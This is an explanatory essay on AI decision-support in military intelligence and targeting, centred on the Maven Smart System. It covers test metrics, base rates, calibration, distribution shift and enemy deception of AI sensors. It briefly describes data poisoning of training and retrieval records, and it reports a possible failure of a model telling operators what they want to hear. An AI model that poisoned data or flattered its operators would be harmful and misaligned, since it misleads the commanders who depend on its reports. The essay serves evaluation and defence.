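# AI-Assisted Intelligence in Large-Scale War: How Deception, Fatigue, Lost Communications and Pressure Degrade Decisions

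## What AI does in intelligence and targeting, and what a large war changes

Military intelligence means finding out where an enemy is, what it has and what it is likely to do. Targeting means choosing what to attack and with which weapon, then checking what the attack achieved. Both require staffs to read far more material than they have time for, and over the past decade armed forces have handed part of that reading to software. An AI decision-support system uses artificial intelligence to turn data into detections, summaries or recommendations to help a person decide. The person and the software form a human-machine team, and whether a decision is right depends on both.

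Several armies already have such systems. In *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) name Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, Chinese experiments and the American Maven Smart System. They found no single clear definition in the literature and settled on six functions. A system takes in many kinds of data, generates insights for each user, lets users build their own displays, automates steps that follow a decision, shares its knowledge base with other authorised users, and connects directly to older military software. Much of this is ordinary data management, which provides part of the benefit.

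### Large-scale combat operations and peer adversaries

The U.S. Army's main manual, *FM 3-0* (2022), defines "large-scale combat operations" as joint combat that is extensive in scope and number of troops, fought as a campaign for operational and strategic objectives. "Joint" means that more than one service takes part. On land, such operations typically involve several corps and divisions. A division has upwards of ten thousand soldiers, and a corps commands two or more divisions. Heavy casualties often come quickly. The March 2025 edition describes large-scale combat operations as the "most lethal manifestation" of conventional warfare, according to passages reprinted in Maxwell's *Army FM 3-0 (March 2025)* (2025). The Lightning Press' *Armed Conflict*, a commercial extract from Army doctrine, lists high tempo, high consumption of resources and heavy casualties as typical features.

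A peer adversary is an enemy with comparable forces. The Army calls this a "peer threat" and defines it as one with roughly equal combat power near the area of the conflict. A state that could not match the United States worldwide may well do so close to its own border.

Some of the methods the Army expects from such an enemy directly affect intelligence. Information warfare, as the Army uses the term, includes deception, electronic warfare and cyberspace operations. Isolation includes cutting a force's communications and misleading it about its own situation. In "systems warfare", an enemy looks for and attacks the components that everything else depends on; the Army's example is jamming the link between a drone and its controller. Headquarters are also a prime target for massed long-range fire. They can disperse to survive, but this makes command harder.

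The Army illustrates the danger with an attack in eastern Ukraine on 11 July 2014. Several Ukrainian mechanised brigades had moved near the Russian border. Early that morning soldiers noticed a drone circling above them, and soon after it left, rockets from Russian territory began to land. The barrage lasted four minutes and virtually destroyed one battalion. According to reports the Army cites, other systems had detected civilian mobile phones in the assembly area and directed the drone there. A headquarters that relies on AI has the same problem on a larger scale, because the data traffic its software needs can also help an enemy find the software's users.

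How far an army can count on its networks in such a war is disputed. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a short briefing for Congress, reports critics' claim that the Army's current concept of operations needs assured connectivity at nearly every point. The Army replies that its wargames against peers already assume "denied, degraded, intermittent, and limited" conditions, and that it does not rely on technology alone to cope with them. This reply doesn't show whether anyone tests a given piece of software, with its users, under those conditions.

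### One report, from sensor to decision

In American doctrine, targeting follows a cycle of six phases, which a student guide from the Joint Chiefs of Staff lists as the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of capabilities, the commander's decision, execution and assessment. For targets that turn up at short notice, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) use five steps: find, fix, track, target and engage. The following example shows how people and software divide this work. Suppose a reconnaissance drone photographs three long vehicles under nets at the edge of a wood behind the enemy's front.

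During collection, before anything reaches an analyst, a staff officer decides what question the flight should answer, and software may suggest the route or the next place to look. The photograph then joins many other kinds of data. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list sensor and location reports, imagery, intelligence reports, the positions of friendly units, weather, supply data, orders, briefings, social media, commercial feeds and military chat. The software files the photograph by time and place and connects it with whatever else it holds on that wood.

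In detection, a computer-vision model trained on many labelled pictures draws a box around each vehicle and attaches a label, such as "rocket launcher", with a confidence score. An analyst opens the picture and accepts, corrects or rejects the label. The model also influences which pictures the analyst opens, because on a busy day the analyst may skip those without boxes.

Next the staff combine the photograph with other sources, a step known as data fusion. The software might match it with a radio intercept from the same map square and an older report of a rocket unit on the move, and propose that all three concern one object. The analyst has to judge whether they do, including by checking how old the intercept is and whether the sources are independent or two of them started from the same sighting.

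Assessment turns the combined evidence into a statement about the enemy, for example that a unit is probably a rocket battery, is probably reloading and is likely to fire again tonight. A large language model, the kind of AI that reads and writes text, can condense forty reports into a paragraph and draft that statement. The analyst adds what the draft may lack, especially a level of confidence, other explanations that fit the evidence and a note of what information is missing. A fluent summary is risky because it can leave out the one report that contradicts the others.

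A target nomination is a proposal, by a person or a machine, to consider an object for attack. Software can rank the three vehicles against everything else on the list according to the commander's priorities, and suggest which friendly units could reach them. The older way of doing this work sets a low standard. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a 72-hour American cycle for planning air attacks, in which developing and nominating targets takes about 24 hours. Staffs have done most of this work in spreadsheets and slides that they struggle to keep consistent. An error between versions can lead to civilian deaths or an attack on friendly troops, and a single shared system removes that source of error.

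A person then validates the nomination by checking the target's identity and location and how recent the information is, looking for civilians and protected buildings nearby, and applying the law of war and the rules of engagement. Software can display the evidence and the list of sites that forces must not strike, but the person remains responsible for the validation. Errors or gaps in the underlying records can also carry over into the display.

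A commander with the authority to order the attack decides whether to approve it. At this point software can help with "weaponeering", which means working out what type and number of weapons would do the damage the commander wants. Once a human has approved the attack, Maven automatically sends the target data and the fire order to the artillery.

After the strike, staff assess the damage. A model compares new pictures with the old ones, and an analyst judges whether the launchers are destroyed, damaged or untouched. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that Maven and similar tools already support this work and that language models could speed it up. Staff then enter the result into the system as a fact about the enemy. If they record three dummies as destroyed launchers, the next day's assessment starts from a false count.

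Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign against Iran, said in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". That may be true of the approval step, but by then software has helped determine which pictures an analyst opened, which reports belonged together, what the summary contained and what was at the top of the list. The quality of the final decision depends on whether the people at each step had the time, information and willingness to correct the software's output.

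### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 to apply AI to targeting and logistics. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed Katrina Manson, a reporter who has written a history of the project. She traces much of it to Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer who left the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan angry about poor record-keeping on roadside bombs. He wanted to bring AI directly to the people who run operations rather than leave it with intelligence staffs, and this led to the Maven Smart System platform.

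Maven was tested mainly in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which ran its first experiment with the system in August 2020. It did not go especially well. According to MeriTalk (2024), Brigadier General John Cogbill, then the corps' deputy commander, said the original exercise was to take in surveillance data from a broad area, use AI to identify potential targets, and send those digitally to a unit that could fire. By 2022 the system was central to the corps' targeting. It holds the targets that staffs have developed or are developing, and every unit with access sees them in real time. It also receives information about available guns and launchers from the Army's older artillery software and sends back target assignments and fire orders.

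Use of Maven has grown quickly since then. In 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which is responsible for the military's imagery, put the number of active users at 20,000. By early 2026 every combatant command, the top level of American operational headquarters, had licences. CSET's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) records the Pentagon's push to make Maven a formal program of record, which would give it a settled place in the budget. Manson told Hendrix that Maven now uses large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, alongside the computer vision it began with.

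Nearly every account of Maven repeats the claim that 20 people in 2022 did targeting work that took about 2,000 in 2003. The claim compares the XVIII Airborne Corps, using Maven, with the American targeting operation during the invasion of Iraq. It comes from an analysis by CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) for it. The most careful version, on CSET's *MWI Podcast* (2024) page, is that the corps can target artillery as efficiently as the best unit in recent American history with two thousand fewer people.

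So the figure measures staff numbers at a given level of efficiency, not how many nominations were correct. Needing fewer staff is valuable to an army that expects to lose people and to split its headquarters into small, mobile groups, perhaps more so in a large war than in a small one. However, the 2003 cell was supporting an invasion, whereas the corps in 2022 was not itself fighting. Networks, sensors and digital mapping also improved over the nineteen years between them, so the comparison cannot show how much of the saving is due to AI. CSET worked with the corps on a joint project, which gave its researchers unusual access but also makes an outside check desirable.

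Despite the headline number, the corps' own officers were measured in their assessment of Maven. Cogbill gave it a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey*. The ultimate goal was to help a commander make 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, according to the CSET study as reported in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*.

### Too much trust and too little

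A human-machine team can fail even when either the human or the machine is right. Automation bias means following machine advice that is wrong, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Among the vehicles at the edge of the wood, for example, the model labels a timber lorry as a rocket launcher and gives the label a high score. An analyst who would have recognised the lorry in a plain photograph sees the box and the label first, and passes on the wrong identification.

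Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of rejecting machine advice that is right. The same analyst has already found three false alarms today, so when the model flags a fourth vehicle, which is a launcher, she dismisses it within seconds.

The two errors are hard to correct because reducing one tends to increase the other. If a commander warns the staff after a mistaken strike that the software is unreliable, the staff will probably accept less wrong advice but reject more right advice. An evaluator therefore needs to count both errors, since a score for the software alone includes neither.

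### A test and a war side by side

The conditions in which people usually try out software differ from those of a large war in at least five respects.

| | Laboratory test | Large-scale war against a peer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Cooperative: nobody is trying to mislead the system | Hostile: the enemy hides, imitates and plants evidence |
| Users | Rested, with a session of known length | Tired, on long shifts for weeks, with losses among the staff |
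| Networks | Full: all feeds arrive, on time | Broken: feeds arrive late, in part or not at all |
| Time | Ample for checking each recommendation | Scarce, with more recommendations waiting |
| Superiors | Neutral about the answer | Demanding: they want targets, certainty and agreement |

Every condition in the right-hand column also harms a staff that works without AI, so the column shouldn't be read as a list of reasons against using it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that AI processes more information more quickly than human commanders, without needing sleep or giving way to stress. If so, the advantage of a team with AI over a team without it could grow just when conditions are worst. The useful comparison is between a staff with AI and a staff without it in the same war.

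The opposing case is that this software needs a steady supply of good data and working links, which a peer enemy will set out to attack. A staff of 2,000 was slow and expensive, but it held a good deal of knowledge in people's heads and on paper, and many people looked at each target. Twenty people with a broken data feed have less to fall back on. The stresses of war also worsen one another. A tired analyst with little time is least likely to notice a decoy, so testing each stress separately can miss the worst effects.

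Evidence from real wars is thin. The war in Ukraine is the nearest case of large-scale war with AI support. The Army's Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC, 2024) describes Russia as gaining experience there in large-scale combat operations, and expects information warfare to feature prominently in the next fight. Ukraine's Delta has had to work under jamming and bombardment for years. But Delta differs substantially from Maven, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from Ukraine, which has good wartime reasons to advertise its successes and hide its weaknesses.

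The American campaign against Iran in 2026, Operation Epic Fury, is the largest use of Maven in combat so far. Central Command has said that it used a variety of AI tools without naming the system, which Manson identifies as Maven. With a thousand targets in the first 24 hours, the campaign provides useful evidence about workload, haste and old records, including from the strike on a school in the town of Minab. But it was not a war between peers. According to the Army doctrine extracted by The Lightning Press, American forces may hold significant advantages in most domains against a less capable enemy, while a peer can contest them in every domain. No American corps has yet had to rely on Maven while an enemy of equal strength jammed its links and shelled its headquarters.

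## What a test score does and does not tell you

Because there is no evidence from a war between peers, the people who buy and command systems like Maven depend heavily on test scores. In a typical detection test, testers collect images of objects they have already identified, run the model on them and count how often its labels match theirs. The supplier may then report that the model is "95% accurate". That figure can be true even if more than two-thirds of the model's flags are wrong and nobody is trying to deceive it.

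### Two hundred launchers among ten thousand objects

Suppose a model looks for missile launchers among 10,000 objects in satellite images taken behind an enemy's front. Of these objects, 200 are launchers and 9,800 are other things, such as lorries, tractors and sheds. A launcher that the model flags is a true positive, and one that it misses is a false negative. Any other object that it flags is a false positive, and any that it leaves unflagged is a true negative.

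Sensitivity, which engineers also call recall, is the share of real launchers that the model flags. Specificity is the share of other objects that it does not flag. If both are 95%, the results are as follows.

| | Really a launcher | Really something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 190 | 490 | 680 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,310 | 9,320 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. Here it is 190 out of 680, or 28%, so most flagged pictures do not show a launcher. Precision is low because the base rate, the share of all objects that are launchers, is only 2%. False flags on 5% of the 9,800 other objects come to 490, while correct flags on 95% of the 200 launchers come to only 190.

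Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer and is quicker to reuse. In its odds form it says:

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, which is one minus the specificity. For this model it is 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19. Before the flag, the odds that an object is a launcher are 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49. Multiplying these odds by 19 gives 19 to 49 after the flag, which is a probability of 19 ÷ (19 + 49), or 28%.

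An evaluator can now change the base rate without rebuilding the table. Many test sets contain far more launchers than any real landscape, because testers need enough examples to measure sensitivity. If half the objects in the test are launchers, the odds are 1 to 1 before a flag and 19 to 1 after it, and the tester correctly reports a precision of 95%. In a quiet sector with 20 launchers among 10,000 objects, the odds after a flag are 19 to 499 and precision is below 4%. The model and image quality are the same in all three cases.

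In this example, raising specificity improves precision far more than raising sensitivity does. Raising sensitivity from 95% to 100% lifts precision only from 28% to 29%. Raising specificity to 99% cuts false alarms from 490 to 98 and lifts precision to 66%. For nine flags in ten to be right, the model could produce only about 21 false alarms, which requires a specificity of roughly 99.8%. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how reliable the flags are, because a model that never flagged anything would label 98% of the objects correctly, compared with 95% for the model in the example.

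A second source of evidence can help as much as a better model. If a radio intercept is also 19 times as likely to accompany a launcher as anything else, the odds rise to 361 to 49, a probability of 88%. This calculation holds only if the two sources' errors are independent. An analyst who looks at the same blurred picture as the model will often make the same mistake, so the second opinion adds much less.

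The model can still be useful. A staff with time to open 680 pictures would find about 190 launchers by opening the flagged ones, compared with about 14 by choosing at random. Precision of 28% may be excellent for deciding where to look, but it would be disastrous for choosing what to attack, because about 490 of the flagged pictures show no launcher.

Both percentages also depend on the threshold someone chooses. The model gives each object a score and flags those that reach the threshold. Lowering it makes the model flag more launchers, but also more tractors. An evaluator should therefore ask for sensitivity and specificity at the same threshold, and check that the unit will use that threshold.

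Specificity is hard to measure on real imagery, because nobody can say how many "other objects" an empty field contains. Testers often count false alarms per square kilometre instead. *The Economist*'s review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), reports that the system was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. At that rate, it would produce 1,000 false alarms over 100 square kilometres. If that area contained 50 real vehicles and the model found every one, precision would be just under 5%.

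### Why a model can be confident and wrong

A model is well calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right, so that about 90 of every 100 labels with 90% confidence are correct. Calibration matters a great deal to a tired or busy analyst, who may use confidence scores to decide which pictures to check again.

A change in the base rate alone can ruin calibration. In the test where half the objects were launchers, a flag with a 95% confidence score was right 95% of the time. In the field, where one object in fifty is a launcher, the same flag is right 28% of the time, but the screen will still show 95% unless someone corrects the scores.

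The other common cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built and tested on and the data it receives in use. In the best-known military example, from 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental target-recognition program that had performed well under ideal conditions. Its first data came from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from a different sensor, looking for several missiles from nearly overhead. On that data, the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", according to Defense One's December 2021 article, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

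Simpson said the program was about 25% accurate and about 90% confident. This is often misreported as a fall from 90% accuracy to 25%, but he gave no figure for its accuracy under the original conditions. Military Times distinguishes accuracy from confidence but places the result "in real conditions", whereas Simpson was describing a test. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the case cannot show how much the new angle alone reduced accuracy. It does show that a model's confidence can be high even when its accuracy has collapsed.

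A typical image classifier scores a picture by dividing 100% among the labels available to it. If a strange picture looks slightly like a launcher and not at all like a lorry or a tractor, "launcher" can receive nearly the whole 100%, even though nothing in the training data closely resembles the picture. The score compares the labels with one another and doesn't measure how familiar the picture is. Engineers can add a separate check for unfamiliar images or correct the scores with fresh examples, but they need examples from the new conditions to know whether either works.

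### What happened to Maven when the landscape changed

Project Maven encountered most of the common forms of distribution shift. Its early models learned largely from drone video of the Middle East. *Point, click, destroy* reports that the models succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan but 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

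In Ukraine in early 2022, snow, battle damage and a new enemy's equipment reduced the models' detection scores to between 10% and 30%. Manson told The Wire China that the models could not reliably recognise tanks or identify those that had lost their turrets, so they were no help in assessing the results of a strike. At sea, a drop of spray on the lens of a boat's only camera can make the software lose track of a ship. No enemy caused these failures on purpose, and deliberate decoys can cause more.

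The scores in Ukraine did recover. The Americans gathered more satellite images, including of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and had suppliers retrain the models, sometimes overnight, according to Manson in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). By May the XVIII Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine, with a record of 267 in one day, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book (Kraus, 2026).

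Supporters of these systems are right to cite this as good evidence that retraining works. However, the Americans retrained the models from outside the war, with their own networks and headquarters intact and an unusually convenient set of tanks to photograph. In a war of their own, the first weeks might matter most, and the models would not yet have adjusted.

### Reading the published figures

Critics of Maven most often quote test results from a 2024 Bloomberg report. Soldiers of the XVIII Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and about 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats the 60% and 84% figures and notes that the training data emphasised deserts.

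The comparison is useful but leaves out information an evaluator needs. "Correctly identified a tank" seems to mean sensitivity, the share of actual tanks identified, or perhaps the share of correct labels for objects already pointed out. Neither would measure how often the soldiers or the software called something else a tank. The summary also omits how many images the test contained and how long the soldiers had to look at them.

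The same system can look good on one measure and bad on another. An early account, Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, repeated a report that after a week of combat trials the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. Kraus writes that more than half of Maven's early detections were incorrect, which means its precision was below 50%. The two figures may come from different places or versions, but both could also be true of one system. The launcher model, for example, is 95% accurate with a precision of 28%.

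Nearly all the detailed public figures on Maven's failures, including those in the Bloomberg report, come from Manson's reporting. A book review, two podcasts and a magazine interview repeat these figures but do not independently confirm them.

These figures are also out of date, since the software has changed repeatedly. More recent evidence is mostly descriptive. In 2023 the Americans began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and in the summer of 2025 they showed the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. In 2026 Manson told The Wire China that accuracy was still "not where anyone would want it to be", and said on Bateman and Manson's podcast that automatic target recognition on board attack drones had not yet succeeded.

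A more favourable account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published in 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. It describes a dramatic improvement since the corps' exercises of 2023 and 2024. Neither account gives a current false-alarm rate, the number an evaluator needs most, so neither the old scores nor the recent praise can prove whether today's Maven is good or poor.

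### Language models are harder to score

An evaluator can apply the same ideas when a language model condenses forty reports into one paragraph, even though there is no box on a picture to mark right or wrong. Sensitivity is then the share of important facts in the reports that appear in the summary, and precision is the share of statements in the summary that the reports support. The model is well calibrated if the things it calls "probable" turn out to be true about as often as that word implies.

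Public results of this kind are hard to find for intelligence analysis, and the closest military trials tested planning. In the Air Force's DASH-2 exercise, staff proposed ways of striking a set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. People produced three plans in about 16 minutes and AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense (2025). For the first exercise in the series, the Air Force claimed a sevenfold gain in speed with no more mistakes than people made. But The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that the algorithms could still propose bad or nonsensical options, which people had to catch. Usable plans per hour, after checking, would be a better measure than plans per second.

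Claims about Maven's language models have the same weakness. An unnamed official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that the models make targeting five times faster, a figure CSIS repeats. That figure doesn't show whether staff are nominating the right targets. In their policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that armed forces may not have tested the commercial models inside these systems enough for security and reliability. One possible failure they list is a model telling operators what they want to hear. They draw their list mainly from experiments outside the military, so it is more useful as a guide to what to test than as a record of what has gone wrong in Maven.

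Some intelligence questions have no settled answer when they are asked. Someone can check whether a vehicle was a launcher by going to look at it, but whether an enemy commander will attack tomorrow depends on a choice he may not have made yet. A CSET review of decision-support systems distinguishes predictions that follow physical laws from predictions that involve people, for which good models and directly observed data are lacking. A high score for predicting a missile's path is therefore weak evidence that a system can forecast a commander's intentions.

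### Too few wars to learn from

Any test needs examples, and those relevant to combat are hard to collect. A car maker can film pedestrians from every angle and in all weather, but pictures of Russian or Chinese surface-to-air missiles are much harder to get. Armed forces often have many images from one viewpoint, usually overhead, and very few from any other. Developers can fill the gap with artificial images, which may help with training, but a good score on them does not show whether the model can recognise real objects.

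Armed forces have also thrown away or spoiled much of their data. Maven's founders found years of drone video stored in cupboards in an unusable form. The Navy's submarine-hunting aircraft wiped their hard drives after every mission. Military volunteers labelled images inconsistently, and some got so fed up that they scrawled obscenities on them. Bad labels make test scores less reliable as well as harming training, because a model can be marked wrong for a correct answer or right for an incorrect one. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, and the Maven team cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

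Small samples make a score much less certain than it looks. Suppose testers have only 20 pictures of a new launcher under snow and the model finds 19. The score is again 95%, but the usual 95% confidence interval for the true sensitivity runs from about 75% to nearly 100%. With 190 out of 200, it would run from about 91% to 97%. Both ranges assume that the pictures are independent, but 200 frames from one flight over one launcher are closer to a single example than to 200 separate ones.

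In war, staffs examine the objects a model flags, so over time they can estimate its precision. They seldom examine the 9,320 objects it passed over, so the ten missed launchers stay unknown until one of them fires. A unit can't measure sensitivity in the field unless someone regularly searches a random sample of unflagged pictures. Without that check, a model that has begun to miss more launchers may appear to be doing well because its false alarms have also fallen.

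### The model's score is not the team's score

In the launcher example, the model flags 680 objects, and the same model with the same test score can lead to different results depending on how the analysts treat those flags. If they accept every flag, they nominate 190 launchers and 490 other objects. If they work carefully, keeping 90% of the real launchers and rejecting 90% of the false alarms, they nominate 171 launchers and 49 other objects. Precision rises to 78%, and the share of all launchers found drops from 95% to about 86%. If they have stopped looking at the flags, they find whatever they would have found without the model.

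Maven's users have done versions of each. Kraus recounts that one officer described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The officer may have trusted it blindly, or may have been experienced and confirming obvious targets. Only a count of the errors would show which. In Somalia, the first algorithms picked up everything, and their labels flickered on and off as the software judged each video frame separately. Manson told Hendrix that the analysts soon stopped using them.

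The Maven team then sent someone to work alongside the analysts and adjust how the system displayed its results. One question was whether to mark a person with an open box or a solid blob, which might cover a weapon on the person's shoulder. This choice doesn't affect the model's test score, but it could affect whether an analyst makes a fatal mistake. The combination of analysts and software had been nearly worthless for weeks, but it later produced a useful result during a live operation, when an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom no human had noticed.

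### Compared with what?

Supporters of AI have a strong reply to much of the criticism, which is that people make terrible mistakes without it too. During the withdrawal from Kabul in 2021, an American drone strike that did not use Maven killed ten civilians. A member of the Maven team later claimed that the civilians would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone cameras sooner. Another member, who had seen American forces fire on their own side in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken that shot.

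Kabul proves that a staff working without AI can make a serious mistake. The claim that AI would have prevented it is a guess by people who had spent years building the product. Still, they are right that AI should not be required to be flawless.

The old process also has a weakness, because people never look at most of the material. A test on selected pictures does not reveal this. According to the Modern War Institute (2026), part of the U.S. Military Academy at West Point, algorithms can examine more material than people can, though not necessarily more accurately. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. Some drone video from Iraq and Afghanistan was never watched at all.

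The comparison between 84% and 60% therefore depends on how many pictures the soldiers and the model can each examine. If soldiers find 84% of the tanks in the pictures they open but have time for only a tenth of the pictures, they find about 8% of all the tanks. A model that finds 60% and checks every picture finds about seven times as many. The soldiers find more tanks than the model only if they can open more than about 71% of the pictures. In snow, where the model finds 30%, they need to open only about 36%. The calculation leaves out false alarms, which would count against whichever side produced more of them, and it assumes an army uses either soldiers or the model, when most would use both.

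Speed can matter as much as coverage. Shortly before one planned American drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the Maven team later ran its software on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. That is impressive, but it is only one video, chosen afterwards, and software that flags everything would also have detected him quickly.

To settle the matter, someone would have to give both teams the same imagery and the same amount of time, then count what each found, missed and wrongly flagged. The Maven team struggled to do this because, as Manson told The Wire China, it had no baseline for how accurate people were.

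## Deception: when the enemy supplies the evidence

The launcher model flagged lorries and sheds by mistake, although nobody had disguised them. An enemy who expects such a model can change the evidence it receives and so influence which errors it makes. A test without an opponent gives little idea of how often this will work.

Military deception means misleading an enemy so that he acts in a way that helps the deceiver. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) explains that American doctrine aims deception at the enemy's commander and treats his sensors and analysts mainly as a way of reaching him. A 2022 Marine Corps publication expands the targets to include the machines people rely on.

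Some deceptions leave a commander unsure what to believe. Others strengthen a false belief he already holds, which can leave him "especially certain and very wrong", according to U.S. Army doctrine reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. In an AI decision-support system, the same result could be a false statement with a high confidence score.

*To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that China's armed forces already train for this under the name "counter-AI warfare". Troops learn to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, to feed bad data into opponents' systems, and to overload their computers with noise. Troops also practise noticing when their own machines are wrong.

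### Four ways to spoil the evidence

Hiding real objects disrupts the start of the chain, during collection and detection. Russia, for instance, often uses smoke and mist generators to obscure important sites in satellite images. The model then misses objects it would otherwise have found, and they don't appear on the staff's map.

Suppose camouflage cuts the launcher model's sensitivity from 95% to 50%. The model finds 100 launchers instead of 190, its false alarms stay at 490, and precision falls from 28% to 17%. The analysts see 590 flags instead of 680, which they may mistake for a drop in enemy activity. To count the launchers the model missed, an evaluator has to hide vehicles in known places during a trial, or search pictures that the model did not flag.

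False evidence can mislead several steps of the analysis. A dummy vehicle can mislead detection, false radio traffic can mislead fusion, and a staged troop build-up can mislead assessment, where the conclusion may be wrong even if every observation is accurate. An evaluator would see more flags and lower precision. Damage reports may later expose the deception, because a staff that counts destroyed dummies as launchers can report more launchers destroyed than the enemy owned.

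A false signal can also get civilians killed by drawing fire onto the place where they live, and the deceiver may share responsibility for their deaths. A post on the international law blog Opinio Juris (2026) describes the law on such deceptions as ill-defined and heavily dependent on the facts of each case.

Flooding overloads the queue of flags that the software raises for the analyst. The extra objects or signals need not be very convincing if there are enough of them. An evaluator would see the backlog grow and analysts open a smaller share of the flags, even if the model performs as well as it did in the test.

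An enemy can corrupt stored or open-source data long before a drone takes off. It may plant false pictures, reports or web pages in a model's training data, or in the records the model searches when it drafts a summary. Engineers call this data poisoning. It may leave test scores unchanged, because test pictures from the same corrupted store can contain the same errors. An evaluator should look for answers that change after someone updates the records, errors that cluster around one type of object, and several reports that trace back to one origin.

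All of these can resemble an ordinary malfunction. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British Foreign Office, analyses five scenarios of attacks on military AI and finds that the difficulty of telling an attack from a normal failure can lead to miscalculation and mistrust. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2026) lists both deception and gaps in sensor coverage as sources of biased data. A staff that sees precision fall may not know which of the two is the cause.

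One easy check is to keep a protected set of old pictures with known answers and rerun the model on them. If the score has dropped, the model or the software around it has changed. If the score is unchanged, it is more likely that the scene has changed, for example because of decoys or snow.

### Two hundred launchers and four hundred decoys

In the earlier launcher example, the model flags 95% of the 200 launchers and 5% of the 9,800 other objects. The enemy now adds 400 decoys, and the model, using data from the first sensor, flags 80% of them as launchers. Both figures are hypothetical. The 320 flagged decoys raise the total number of flags from 680 to 1,000, and precision falls from 28% to 19%.

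The supplier's figures for sensitivity and specificity remain true, but neither describes how the model treats decoys.

Decoys also reduce the number of launchers the staff finds, even if analysts recognise every decoy as soon as they open the picture. Before the decoys, a staff with time for 680 pictures could open every flag and find 190 launchers. With the decoys, there are 1,000 flags, and if the staff opens 680 of them at random, it finds about 129 launchers.

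The obvious remedy is to add a second sensor. Suppose it is a radar with the same sensitivity and specificity as the first sensor, and that its errors on ordinary objects are independent of the first sensor's. The staff keep only the objects that both flag. The table gives average results, so some counts are not whole numbers.

| Case | Launchers kept | Ordinary objects kept | Decoys kept | Precision |
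|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sensor only, no decoys | 190 | 490 | 0 | 28% |
| First sensor only, 400 decoys | 190 | 490 | 320 | 19% |
| Both sensors, no decoys | 180.5 | 24.5 | 0 | 88% |
| Both sensors, decoys fool both together | 180.5 | 24.5 | 320 | 34% |
| Both sensors, second accepts 80% of the remaining decoys | 180.5 | 24.5 | 256 | 39% |
| Both sensors, second treats decoys as ordinary clutter | 180.5 | 24.5 | 16 | 82% |

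Without decoys, the second sensor removes nearly all the false alarms and raises precision to 88%. If the decoys fool both sensors, precision is only 34%, and 320 of the 525 objects with two confirmations are decoys. If the second sensor confirms only 5% of decoys, as it does with ordinary clutter, precision is 82%.

By Bayes' rule, the second sensor's agreement multiplies the odds that an object is a launcher rather than a lorry by 19. It barely changes the odds that the object is a launcher rather than a decoy that fools both sensors, multiplying them by 0.95. The analyst still sees two confirmations on the screen, but agreement between sources is evidence against a decoy only if the same decoy cannot fool both.

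Buying a different kind of sensor does not guarantee this. In the fifth row of the table, the second sensor judges separately but still accepts 80% of the decoys that reach it, and precision is barely better than when one trick fools both. Three in four double-flagged objects would be launchers only if the second sensor accepted no more than about 11% of the decoys that fooled the first. Separate test reports for each sensor do not contain this share, but an evaluator can measure it by presenting the same realistic decoys to both sensors and recording the results together.

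Intelligence officers have known a version of this rule since at least 1981, when a CIA research project named it Jones's Lemma after R. V. Jones, a British scientist who advised Churchill's government in the Second World War. Under this lemma, deception becomes harder as the victim gains more channels of information, but within limits, the more of those channels the deceiver controls, the more likely the victim is to believe him.

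With modern equipment, one deceiver can control several channels. *Thinking Through Deception on the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Posey and Zesinger, 2025) describes emitters that disguise an aircraft across several parts of the spectrum, so that an array of sensors might identify a bomb-carrying aircraft as an unarmed cargo plane. This is a possibility for planners to consider, not a trial result, but it is a practical example of the 34% case.

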